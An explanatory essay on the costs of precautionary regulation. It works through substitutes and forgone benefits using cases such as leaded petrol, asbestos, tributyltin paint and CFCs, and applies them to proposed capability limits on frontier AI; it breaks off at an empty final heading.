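# The cost of precaution about AI: substitutes, forgone benefits and limits on the most capable models

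## What does precaution cost, and why do substitutes matter?

Precaution means restricting or delaying an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. Regulators have used it, or been urged to use it, on drinking-water contaminants, industrial solvents, genetically modified crops, new medicines and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). It can prevent injuries that would have continued for years while scientists argued about the cause. But people also lose the use of something they wanted, and how much they lose depends on what they can use instead. A driver who can't buy one brake cleaner buys another. Some policy analysts think AI is different because it has no ready substitute, and conclude that people would lose far more from precaution about AI than they ever did from precaution about chemicals. Others answer that nobody needs to restrict all of AI.

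### The precautionary principle

The idea behind such restrictions is called the precautionary principle. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when the government faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. More than twenty definitions now exist, and *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) orders the main ones by strictness.

The standard text of the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". That wording leaves out minor harms and measures that cost more than they are worth, so a government that follows it still has to work out what a restriction would cost.

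The strong form drops both conditions. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) called for precautionary measures against any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry the activity out. It did not mention cost, but it did ask decision-makers to consider "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, took a still stricter position in 2002, when he told a US Senate committee that an activity with uncertain but significant risks should wait until science shows that the damage will not happen. Kaivanto points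 out that this, taken literally, is a higher standard than "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong form. His *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) accepts the weak form, which it compares to buying a smoke alarm, but argues that every option carries risks, so a regulator who applied the strong form consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. For example, a tighter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year, and it might have saved more than 100 lives annually or as few as six. But spending makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the more pessimistic estimates of that effect, spending $200 million could itself cause around 30 deaths. Sunstein calls the good that a restricted activity would have done "opportunity benefits". His standard example is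 the "drug lag", in which long testing protects patients from bad medicines but delays good ones. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong form, arguing that it pushes firms to research the hazards of their own products.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who has to decide before the evidence is in may restrict something safe (a false positive) or permit something harmful (a false negative). Most of the case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) are false negatives. A false positive deprives people of benefits without protecting them from anything, while a false negative can damage their health or kill them.

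Kaivanto argues that the weak principle amounts to counting both costs in full. Its supposed rival, the "innovation principle", which a European industry group began to promote in 2013, calls on lawmakers to assess how each new rule affects innovation. The mild version of that principle amounts to the same thing. The two camps become irreconcilable only when one treats the error it most wants to avoid as infinitely bad, because then no gain on the other side can outweigh it.

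### Counting the cost

The forgone benefit of a restriction is the value people would have had from a technology, minus the value of its best substitute, where the substitute is whatever they would use in its absence. To get the cost of precaution, add up the forgone benefit over every use and every year of the restriction, then add the cost of switching and the cost of enforcement:

*C* = Σ (*V* − *S*) + *K* + *E*

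*V* is the technology's value in one use in one year, *S* is the best substitute's value in that use and year, *K* is the cost of switching, and *E* is the cost of enforcement.

Suppose a solvent is worth 100 a year to the firms that buy it (the unit doesn't matter). If another solvent does the same work and is worth 95, a ban costs 5 a year. If there is no other solvent and the work stops, the ban costs 100 a year, although the solvent's hazards are the same. Switching costs also matter more when the yearly loss is small. If firms with a substitute must spend 20 on new equipment, that equals four years of their forgone benefit, so the switch may hurt them more than the inferior product does.

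The factor of twenty also applies to the amount of evidence a regulator should want. Suppose the solvent would do 1,000 of damage a year if harmful, no test can yet tell whether it is, and the substitute is harmless. Under Kaivanto's comparison of expected error costs, a ban is then cheaper once the probability of harm multiplied by the damage exceeds the cost of the ban. With the substitute on the market, the threshold is a probability of 0.5 percent, since 0.005 × 1,000 is 5. Without it, the threshold is 10 percent. Formal models of waiting add time and growth to this comparison, but the basic trade-off is the same.

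Real products have many uses, and the gap between *V* and *S* varies among them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the solvent perchloroethylene use by use in *Perchloroethylene (PCE); Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). It banned every consumer use and most industrial and commercial ones. The EPA's announcement described safer alternatives as "readily available" for the majority of uses. Dry cleaners got ten years to phase the solvent out. Refineries and aircraft manufacturers could keep using it under workplace controls. Refineries need it to regenerate the catalysts used to make an estimated 45 percent of the American gasoline pool. NASA received a ten-year exemption for certain emergency uses because the EPA found no feasible safer alternative for them.

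Under the U.S. law on toxic chemicals, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the EPA first decides whether a substance poses an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider cost in that decision. When it then chooses a restriction and a transition period, it must consider whether feasible alternatives will be reasonably available by the time the ban takes effect. In the European Union, a company that wants permission to keep using a listed substance must describe a "non-use scenario", meaning what it would do without the substance, such as adopting the best alternative, closing a plant or moving elsewhere. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks whether the description is convincing. A suitable alternative must be technically and economically feasible, and ECHA also expects it to carry lower risks than the original.

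That last condition matters because *S* has to be net of any harm the substitute does. Replacing a hazardous product with a similarly harmful one is called a regrettable substitution, and perchloroethylene could easily have become an example. According to *EPA Finalizes Bans of Solvents TCE and PCE* (2024), from AIHA, the American association of workplace-health specialists, firms often use perchloroethylene and another solvent, trichloroethylene, in place of each other. The EPA issued rules on both at once. Had it banned only trichloroethylene, some users would presumably have switched to perchloroethylene, and much of the health gain would have been lost.

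### Bans, delays and limits

The discussion so far has mostly concerned full bans, which withdraw a technology altogether. A delay only postpones it, while a capability limit holds back versions above a set level of ability and leaves the others in use. Each forgoes different benefits, so a figure for "the cost of precaution" means little unless we know which restriction it describes. In discussing the two errors, Kaivanto likewise argues that the loss from a mistaken restriction depends on which restriction it is, and that a complete halt is only one end of a range.

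Under a full ban, people lose *V* − *S* every year the ban lasts, while under a three-year delay they lose it for three years. Some of the loss from a delay is still permanent. For example, a patient who dies during a drug's extra year of testing gains nothing from its later approval.

Under a capability limit, the permitted versions of a technology are the substitute. If the existing versions are worth 100 a year and a stronger one would be worth 130, holding back the stronger one costs 30 a year. Chemical regulation allows similar limits. Besides banning a substance outright, the EPA may ban it for a particular use, or only above a set concentration in that use.

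Proposals often mix the types. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes applying the precautionary principle to AI, sorted precautionary AI policies into three groups, depending on whether they treat AI as too dangerous to allow at all, to allow unless proven safe, or to allow without strict regulation. The second and third groups restrict AI without banning it outright, but a demand for proof of safety is a delay of unknown length, and it becomes a ban if nobody can supply the proof.

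### Models, training and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run the program on text, images or other material and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to improve the output. This process is called training, and the total amount of calculation it takes is called training compute. Governments have used training compute as a rough proxy for ability because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models above certain compute thresholds, until President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

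Language models have grown much larger since 2018. Google's BERT, released that year, had 340 million parameters and was trained on about 3.3 billion words. By Kaivanto's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion words.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year can be unremarkable the next. Frontier models are also general-purpose, and people use the same one to draft a letter, write software or get an explanation of a blood test. Many economists regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions.

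### The argument and the reply

The case for thinking that precaution about AI is unusually expensive has four steps.

1. When regulators restricted hazardous products in the past, something else usually did the job nearly as well, so people gave up little.
2. AI has thousands of uses, and no single product could replace it in all of them.
3. The cost of precaution consists mainly of forgone benefits, summed over uses and years.
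4. Therefore precaution about AI costs far more than precaution about hazardous chemicals did.

Step 2 draws on the idea of a general-purpose technology. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares rules that discourage experimentation with AI to slowing the spread of electricity or computers. It argues that such rules reduce output and cost money to administer in the short run, and keep new products and inventions from appearing in the long run. The long-run losses are hard to see because people don't notice the absence of things that were never invented. ITIF lists more everyday losses, including higher prices, fewer options for consumers and slower economic growth. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, mentions vaccine development and protein structure prediction among the benefits that a society would risk losing by restricting AI.

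Step 1 is a claim about history, and someone could accept all of the argument's claims about AI and still doubt Step 1. The conclusion also concerns only cost. By the rule in the solvent example, an expensive restriction can still be worth having if the possible damage is large enough, and many experts who worry about AI fear a catastrophe.

The reply leaves the formula alone and disputes what people would actually have to give up.

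1. Many advocates of precaution want to restrict only the most capable models, or models more capable than any that now exist.
2. Under such a limit people keep every model below the line, and those models serve as the substitute.
3. The forgone benefit is therefore only the extra value that the withheld models would have added.
4. So most of AI's benefits would stay in place.

A statement of October 2025 proposed a capability limit with a condition for lifting it. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely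 and controllably. The organisers denied wanting to slow AI as a whole. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, they asked for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, and the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, acknowledged that many people want powerful AI for science and medicine.

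Critics doubt that limits on the most capable models would sacrifice as little as this suggests. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that such proposals fall hardest on open models, which anyone can download, because legislators would allow their release only at low levels of risk. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that overly strict rules could push development into countries with less oversight, in which case people would live with the restriction without getting the protection. Kaivanto raises a problem for both the argument and the critics' reply. The possible uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended, and without a full list of them nobody can assign values to *V* and *S* for a restriction on the model itself, as a regulator can for a restriction on a solvent.

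## Were the hazardous products of the past easy to replace?

*Late lessons from early warnings* is an obvious source for checking Step 1 of the argument about AI, the claim that hazardous products usually had good substitutes. The European Environment Agency (EEA) published its two volumes of case histories in 2001 and 2013. They cover asbestos, leaded petrol, mad cow disease and about thirty other topics, and they often record what else was on the market at the time. They are much weaker evidence on how costly precaution usually is, because of how the agency chose its cases.

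### How the agency chose its cases

For the 14 case studies in the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked specialists in each hazard when the first warnings came, what people did about them, and what costs and benefits followed. For the 2013 volume, according to the agency's *Introduction* (2013), the editors chose topics with the help of an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of environmental and occupational health scientists. They looked for authors who had already studied their case at length. The cases were not chosen by sampling. The agency describes the project as illustrating how damaging and costly it can be to misuse or neglect the precautionary principle.

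All 14 cases in the first volume were false negatives. According to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, the editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

Suppose 100 products come under suspicion and 20 of them turn out to be harmful. Each harmful product does 500 of damage, and restricting any product costs 150. A book about the 20 ignored warnings would describe 10,000 of damage that 3,000 of restrictions could have prevented. But when the warnings came, nobody could tell which 20 products were harmful, so preventing that damage would have meant restricting all 100, at a cost of 15,000. Readers need the other 80 cases to judge a policy of restricting every suspected product, and a collection of ignored warnings leaves them out.

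To try to fill that gap, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checked each one against the later science. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Many of the others were scares that never led to regulation. Only four met their definition of a false positive: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, a warning label on saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did not return.

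They conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced, but their count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A case counted as a false positive only if scientists had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist, so an unsettled case never counted, however much the restriction was costing. A critical review published by Cambridge Network, a business membership organisation, also stressed that the finding depends on the definition. Four out of 88 is not an error rate either, because the 88 are complaints about regulation rather than a list of precautionary rules.

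The chapter also offers very little evidence about the benefits people lose when a ban is mistaken. Of its four confirmed false positives, only food irradiation involved keeping a useful technology from people. The vaccination campaign and the extra maize were government actions rather than bans, and shoppers could still buy saccharin.

The two volumes are more helpful on substitutes, because each history concerns a real product that people had to replace. The selection still matters, though, because governments eventually restricted every product discussed below. A product that they found too useful to restrict, as fossil fuels long were, would not appear. David Gee, who initiated the project, also co-wrote its chapters on asbestos and leaded petrol, so the judgement that a substitute was good enough sometimes comes from people who think governments should have acted sooner.

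### Five products and their uses

The table covers five well-known cases. PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are oily liquids that manufacturers used mainly in electrical equipment. Tributyltin is a tin compound that shipowners used in paint to keep barnacles and weed off hulls. DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. Countries acted at different times, so the table gives the dates of the main restrictions.

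| Product | First warning | Effective action | Substitutes at the time of the warning | Cost or performance gap | Uses left exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922, from a chemist to the US Public Health Service | US phase-out from the 1970s, with a 90 percent cut in 1986; Europe from the 1980s to 2005 | Petrol blended with alcohol or benzol | Similar engine performance; alcohol cost more, by a disputed amount | Older engines, through a small lead allowance; aircraft petrol |
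| Asbestos | 1898, from a British factory inspector | Bans in France in 1997 and in the UK and EU in 1998–99 | Unclear in 1898; mineral wool for some insulation by the 1940s | Asbestos was cheaper; good alternatives for most uses by the 1970s | Temporary French exemptions, reviewed every year |
| PCBs | 1936, skin and liver disease in workers | Limits on open uses in the early 1970s; end of US manufacture in 1979 | Mineral oil in transformers | Mineral oil burns easily; PCBs hardly burn | Sealed electrical equipment already in service |
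| Tributyltin paint | 1970–71, deformed sea snails near harbours | Small boats from 1982; all ships in 2008 | Copper paint | Copper worked less well and corroded aluminium | Ships over 25 metres, until 2008; aluminium hulls in the US |
| DES in pregnancy | 1938, tumours in animals; a 1953 trial found no benefit | 1971 in the US, later in several European countries | No drug at all | None, since DES did not prevent miscarriage | Cancer treatment |

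Leaded petrol best fits the premise that hazardous products were easy to replace. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful engines, but petrol ignited too early in them, a fault called knock. Its researchers found in 1921 that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon cured it. By 1925, according to Kovarik (2005) in *ETHYL*, Sun Oil sold petrol with butyl alcohol, Arco sold a blend with benzol (an old name for benzene), and about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. Yet Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors research, told chemists in April 1925 that lead was "the only material available". Less than four years earlier he had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on a 30 percent alcohol blend and praised the fuel. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, American military tests in 1933 found that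 petrol with 20 percent alcohol matched leaded petrol almost exactly in power, but the military never published the results. Kovarik also wrote that chapter's section on alcohol, so much of the case for alcohol rests on one historian, although he works from company memos and government reports.

Estimates of the cost of alcohol differed widely. Midgley said in 1921 that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. A few years later the Ford Motor Company, a competitor of General Motors, put the cost at 10 to 20 cents. The alcohol in a gallon of 20 percent blend would have cost 40 cents on Midgley's figure and two to four cents on Ford's, less the price of the petrol it replaced. A penny's worth of lead did the same job. In the 1930s an alcohol blend called Agrol sold at 2,000 American service stations for the same price as leaded petrol, which suggests the true gap was nearer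 to Ford's figure. But Agrol cost dealers an extra penny to handle, and its plant closed by 1939. A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would probably have cost drivers a few cents a gallon at most. The companies behind lead stood to lose much more, since Midgley had estimated in 1923 that it could earn them $36 million a year.

By the time the United States acted, many older engines also relied on lead to protect their valves from wear. *Air Pollution* (1986), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported the EPA's conclusion that such engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams of lead per gallon to avoid damage. The EPA (1985) had announced a cut in the limit from 1.10 grams to 0.10, so refiners had to remove nearly all the lead but could leave enough for old cars and tractors to keep running. The burden was still uneven, because low-income and Hispanic households that owned vehicles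 were more likely than average to own ones that required leaded petrol, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal*. When the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, it left out aircraft petrol because no unleaded fuel suited all piston-engined aircraft.

Asbestos is a harder case because it had so many uses. Within 20 years of the start of large-scale mining in 1879, manufacturers had put it into more than 100 products. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, write that substitutes for most of its uses existed by the 1970s, and that many American oil refineries were using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. They attribute the slow switch partly to asbestos cartels and partly to price. Asbestos was cheap because sick workers, insurers and health services bore much of its real cost.

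Some uses of asbestos were valuable, though. Theatre fires killed 2,216 people worldwide in the 1870s and 1880s, by a 1919 estimate whose author claimed that asbestos insulation could have saved 95 percent of them. Asbestos brake linings saved lives too. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, called the material "often irreplaceable" and said that outlawing it in all circumstances would be absurd. Gee and Greenberg object that the journal offered little evidence, and that doctors are poor judges of what engineers can replace. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish what builders could have used instead in 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane first described the danger. Nobody seems to have estimated what a ban would have cost then.

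A later date for banning asbestos is easier to defend. By 1965, most experts had accepted its link with the cancer mesothelioma. A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban that year, instead of in 1993, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders in compensation and work on buildings. The extra amount builders would have paid for substitutes in those 28 years still has to be subtracted, but it would have to be enormous to reverse the result.

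When France banned asbestos in 1997, it allowed temporary exemptions for products containing white asbestos, the most common type, if no effective substitute posed a lower risk to the workers handling it. Officials applied this test to each use separately and had to review each exemption every year.

PCBs were easy to replace in open uses such as paints, sealants and copying paper, where other chemicals could do the job, but harder to replace in sealed electrical equipment. They conduct heat, insulate well and hardly burn, so power companies wanted them in transformers inside buildings. Engineers had filled transformers with mineral oil before PCBs, but mineral oil burns. A US government task force concluded in 1972 that transformers and capacitors still needed PCBs, because a ban would bring more fires and disrupt the electricity supply. Monsanto, the main American maker, stopped selling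 them for open uses at about that time. When the EPA ended manufacture in 1979, it let owners keep most sealed equipment already in service, while makers of new equipment turned to other fluids and designs.

Restrictions on tributyltin paint exempted larger boats and boats with aluminium hulls, and only the second exemption had to do with substitutes. Santillo, Johnston and Langston's *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants* explains that the paint took over much of the market in the 1970s because it worked better than copper. Then oyster larvae began to die in Arcachon Bay, a popular place for pleasure boats on the French Atlantic coast. Annual oyster production there fell from at least 10,000 tonnes to 3,000 by 1981. In 1982 France banned the paint on boats under 25 metres, whose owners could go back to copper, and the oyster beds recovered within a few years. The Alaska State Legislature's *Sponsor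 Statement CS SB 266(RES)* notes that the American law of 1988 also exempted small boats with aluminium hulls. That exemption makes sense because copper paint can corrode aluminium and tributyltin does not.

Large ships were exempt mostly because regulators assumed that they did little harm, since they spent most of their lives on the open sea. Shipowners did value the paint, because a fouled hull burns more fuel and tributyltin let them go longer between visits to dry dock. Later research linked busy shipping lanes to deformed snails far from shore, and one estimate put the amount of tributyltin that ships released into the North Sea at 68 tonnes a year. Coastal Wiki dates the worldwide prohibition to 2008. An exemption therefore doesn't prove that a use had no substitute, because officials sometimes underestimated the harm.

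### A drug that did not work

DES had no substitute in the ordinary sense, but giving it up meant losing less benefit than giving up any of the other four products. Doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago published a trial of some 1,600 pregnant women, about half of whom took DES and the rest a placebo. The women on DES had just as many miscarriages. Doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years, until researchers in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it. In November 1971 the US Food and Drug Administration told doctors to stop using it in pregnancy.

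DES did not save pregnancies, so in the notation of the first section *V* was zero. No other drug did either, making *S* and the forgone benefit zero as well. In 1950 many doctors would have said that a ban would forgo a large benefit, because they believed the drug worked. A controlled trial later showed that it did not. DES did have real uses elsewhere, notably against prostate cancer, and the American restriction on its use in pregnancy did not affect them.

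DES is therefore a poor example of a hazardous product that was easy to replace. It does show that when a product has no substitute, we know little about what is lost by giving it up until someone has measured its benefit.

### When the replacement is harmful too

Among these products, the best-documented regrettable substitution happened in boat paint after the restrictions on tributyltin. Paint makers went back to copper and, to make it work better, added other poisons called booster biocides, which they believed would do less damage to sea life. Two of the most common were the weedkiller diuron and a compound called Irgarol 1051.

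Price and Readman, in *Booster biocide antifoulants*, trace how scientists found out. In the early 1990s researchers were testing the waters of the French Riviera for farm herbicides, and their method happened to pick up Irgarol too. They measured up to 1,700 nanograms per litre (a nanogram is a billionth of a gram). Other scientists then tested what such levels do:

- Long-term exposure to between 63 and 250 nanograms per litre affected the film of algae and microbes that grows on underwater surfaces.
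- At 70 nanograms, Irgarol had half its maximum effect on natural plankton within 72 hours.
- At as little as 60 nanograms, it hindered photosynthesis in the algae that live inside corals and help to feed them.

The highest reading on the Riviera was thus more than 20 times the level that harmed plankton in the tests. Irgarol also breaks down slowly, with a half-life of about 100 days, and later surveys found it in boating areas from Bermuda to Japan.

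It is harder to say whether the switch left the sea worse off. Tributyltin can harm molluscs at less than 10 nanograms per litre, so it is more poisonous to them by weight than the booster biocides, which also don't seem to disrupt hormones as it does. The booster biocides mainly threaten algae and plants, which feed much of the rest of marine life. The evidence is largely that scientists have found these compounds in coastal water at levels that do harm in experiments. Price and Readman call the wider ecological effects poorly understood. Regulators in some countries have since banned some of the compounds.

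Harm from a substitute adds to the cost of a ban. If the substitute in the earlier solvent example did 30 of damage a year, the ban would cost 35 a year instead of 5. A regulator who overlooked that damage would underestimate the cost of precaution by a factor of seven.

Replacing lead in petrol caused a similar problem. After the phase-out, American refiners needed other ways to raise octane, the measure of resistance to knock. By the late 1990s, according to EESI (2016), an environmental policy institute in Washington, 87 percent of the cleaner-burning petrol required in smoggy areas contained an additive called MTBE. It dissolved easily in water and contaminated supplies in many states, so refiners replaced it with ethanol, the alcohol that Midgley had praised in 1921. Some of the alternatives available in 1925 were harmful too. Benzol, for example, prevented knock as well as lead did,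 but it causes cancer.

Asbestos substitutes made of long, thin, durable fibres are likely to cause cancer for the same reason that asbestos does. Britain's safety regulator predicted this in 1979, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency later confirmed it for some synthetic fibres. Glass fibre and mineral wool appear to be much less hazardous, and manufacturers can make them too thick to lodge deep in the lungs.

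### How far the premise holds

Step 1 is roughly right about most uses of these products, at least by the time governments acted, but it is less reliable for the date of the first warning. Drivers could have done without lead in their fuel in 1925, but it isn't clear that builders could have done without asbestos in 1898. Some later substitutes may also have appeared because rules were coming, as people often argue about CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

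Regulators also usually exempted the uses where hazardous products were hardest to replace. They allowed PCBs to remain in sealed transformers and a little lead to remain in fuel for old engines. Partly because of these exemptions, past precaution meant giving up fairly little, so it is a poor guide to how much we would lose from a full ban on anything, including AI. A fairer comparison is with a restriction on AI that also has exemptions.

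Hazardous products of the past did not need a single replacement. Asbestos went into more than 100 products, and no one material replaced it in all of them. Refineries turned to mineral wool, while other users found other materials. So the lack of a single replacement for AI does not by itself distinguish AI from asbestos. AI would differ if a large share of its valuable uses had no good alternative, and finding that out requires going through the uses.

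## Did substitutes exist before the rules or because of them?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the usual example of a product whose substitutes appeared because rules were coming. Manufacturers adopted them for refrigerators in 1928 because earlier refrigerants were flammable or toxic and CFCs were neither. By the 1970s companies also used them in spray cans, in insulating foam and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

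In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs, ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Sunstein has written that American manufacturers were already moving to safe alternatives by then. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had prompted the research into substitutes. The evidence supports Benedick's view for refrigerators but not for spray cans.

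### Spray cans and refrigerators

Spray cans were easy to replace, since deodorant can come in a roll-on and window cleaner in a pump bottle. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and others followed. In 1977 Congress banned most CFC sprays, effective by 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries acted at about the same time. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes these as zero-cost moves. That is true for shoppers, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American CFC makers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

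A roll-on can replace an aerosol deodorant, but a refrigerator needs a fluid that boils at a low temperature and is safe to have in a kitchen. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, began looking for one in the mid-1970s. According to DuPont (1986), the company reported in 1980 that several compounds would suit some uses of CFCs but not all.

Then the threat of regulation faded. The EPA proposed in 1980 to limit other uses, but industry blocked it. The Reagan administration disliked new rules, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. Around 1981 manufacturers stopped working on substitutes, which they expected to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

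In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and its managers came to expect strict American rules. That September the company called for international limits and resumed work on substitutes. The Montreal Protocol, signed a year later, required high-income countries to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. In March 1988, after further evidence that CFCs had caused the hole, DuPont promised to stop making them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the company thought alternatives for key uses were still at least five years away. This was a little too pessimistic, as its researchers had filed 20 patents on chlorine-free refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by the end of 1989,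 and ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* dates the first products to 1991.

Dugoua looked beyond DuPont to the whole field, counting the American patents and scientific articles that mention 14 compounds experts had picked as the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, the study uses 28 industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 few patents mentioned the candidates, and the number was not rising. Between 1988 and 1992 the average candidate appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison would predict, up from 5.4 a year before the treaty. This method counts a patent once for each candidate it names, and many patents name several. Counting each patent only once gives a smaller increase of about 135 percent.

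Patents rose gradually after governments signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been holding back finished inventions, patents should have jumped immediately. European producers had suspected that DuPont supported limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough.

The substitute compounds were already known. Chemists had patented some of them in the 1930s, and factories were making two, though these suited only some uses. But in 1987 nobody yet knew how to make most of the others cheaply in bulk, whether they were safe to breathe, or how to build equipment that could run on them, so refrigerator makers had very little to buy.

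The study is less conclusive about the treaty's own effect. The ozone hole was in the news during the same years and made stricter rules likely regardless of what diplomats signed. Dugoua finds a similar rise in patents for compounds that never went into consumer appliances, so pressure from shoppers is an unlikely cause. But the evidence can't easily separate the effect of the Montreal treaty from that of a general expectation that governments would soon act.

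### Technology forcing

Technology forcing means setting a limit that firms can't yet meet at a reasonable cost, so that they have a reason to invent a way of meeting it. While CFCs were on sale, hardly anyone would pay several times as much for a replacement. A company that developed one would earn its money back only if governments restricted CFCs. Research therefore pays when

*p* × *M* > *R*

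where *p* is the probability of a restriction, *M* is the profit from the substitute if it comes, and *R* is the cost of the research. If the research costs 100 and the profit would be 400, a company should go ahead once it thinks a restriction more than 25 percent likely. On this account DuPont's scientists didn't get worse at chemistry in 1981. Its managers lowered their estimate of *p*, and in 1986 they raised it again.

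The Montreal Protocol raised *p* further because it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving to one of them. *M* was also large, since DuPont expected to sell the new compounds for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with few competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe think this explains much of its support for limits, although company officials always said they had followed the science.

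Early research also made later limits easier to agree on. In 1987, industry thought it could cut production by about half. In 1990, with substitutes on the way, governments agreed to end production in high-income countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

*S*, the value of the best substitute in the first section's formula, therefore depends partly on the restriction. A regulator who counts only the substitutes on sale today will overestimate the cost of a ban that takes effect in ten years.

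### Deadlines and exemptions

Suppose the solvent from the first section has no substitute today, but chemists could develop one worth 95 a year within five years of learning that a ban is certain. If the ban takes effect at once, users lose 100 a year for five years, or 500 in total, and then 5 a year. If it takes effect in five years, users avoid the loss of 500, but people remain exposed until then. If there is a 10 percent probability that the solvent does 1,000 of damage a year, the expected damage over those five years is also 500. Delaying the ban therefore lowers the total expected loss only if the probability of harm is below 10 percent.

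The CFC deadlines worked this way, and governments didn't need to wait for new substitutes before requiring the first cuts. Factories could recycle CFCs or waste less of them, and foam makers could switch to a compound already on sale. Instead of waiting for DuPont, electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC business. Within a decade of the treaty, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 percent.

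The higher price of the new refrigerants had little effect on the price of a refrigerator, because the fluid is a small part of the total. If it accounts for 2 dollars of a 500-dollar refrigerator, a tenfold increase adds 18 dollars, less than 4 percent. Scrapping working equipment would have cost far more, but the phase-out covered new production of CFCs, so owners could keep servicing old machines with recycled ones.

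For a few uses, even the later deadline was too early. In 1992 the treaty's members agreed to allow continued production for "essential uses". A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible and acceptable alternative. Governments had to apply for set quantities in set years. The exemption mainly benefited people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. Drug companies meanwhile worked on replacements, and the most cited patent in Dugoua's collection covers an inhaler that uses an HFC. American pharmacies could sell CFC versions of the most common inhaler until the end of 2008, about 13 years after the general phase-out.

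Some critics still considered the phase-out expensive. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a forecast from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against regulation, put the cost to American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, also for the institute, Lieberman later argued that the costs had been substantial and that scientists had exaggerated the danger.

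### What the avoided harm was worth

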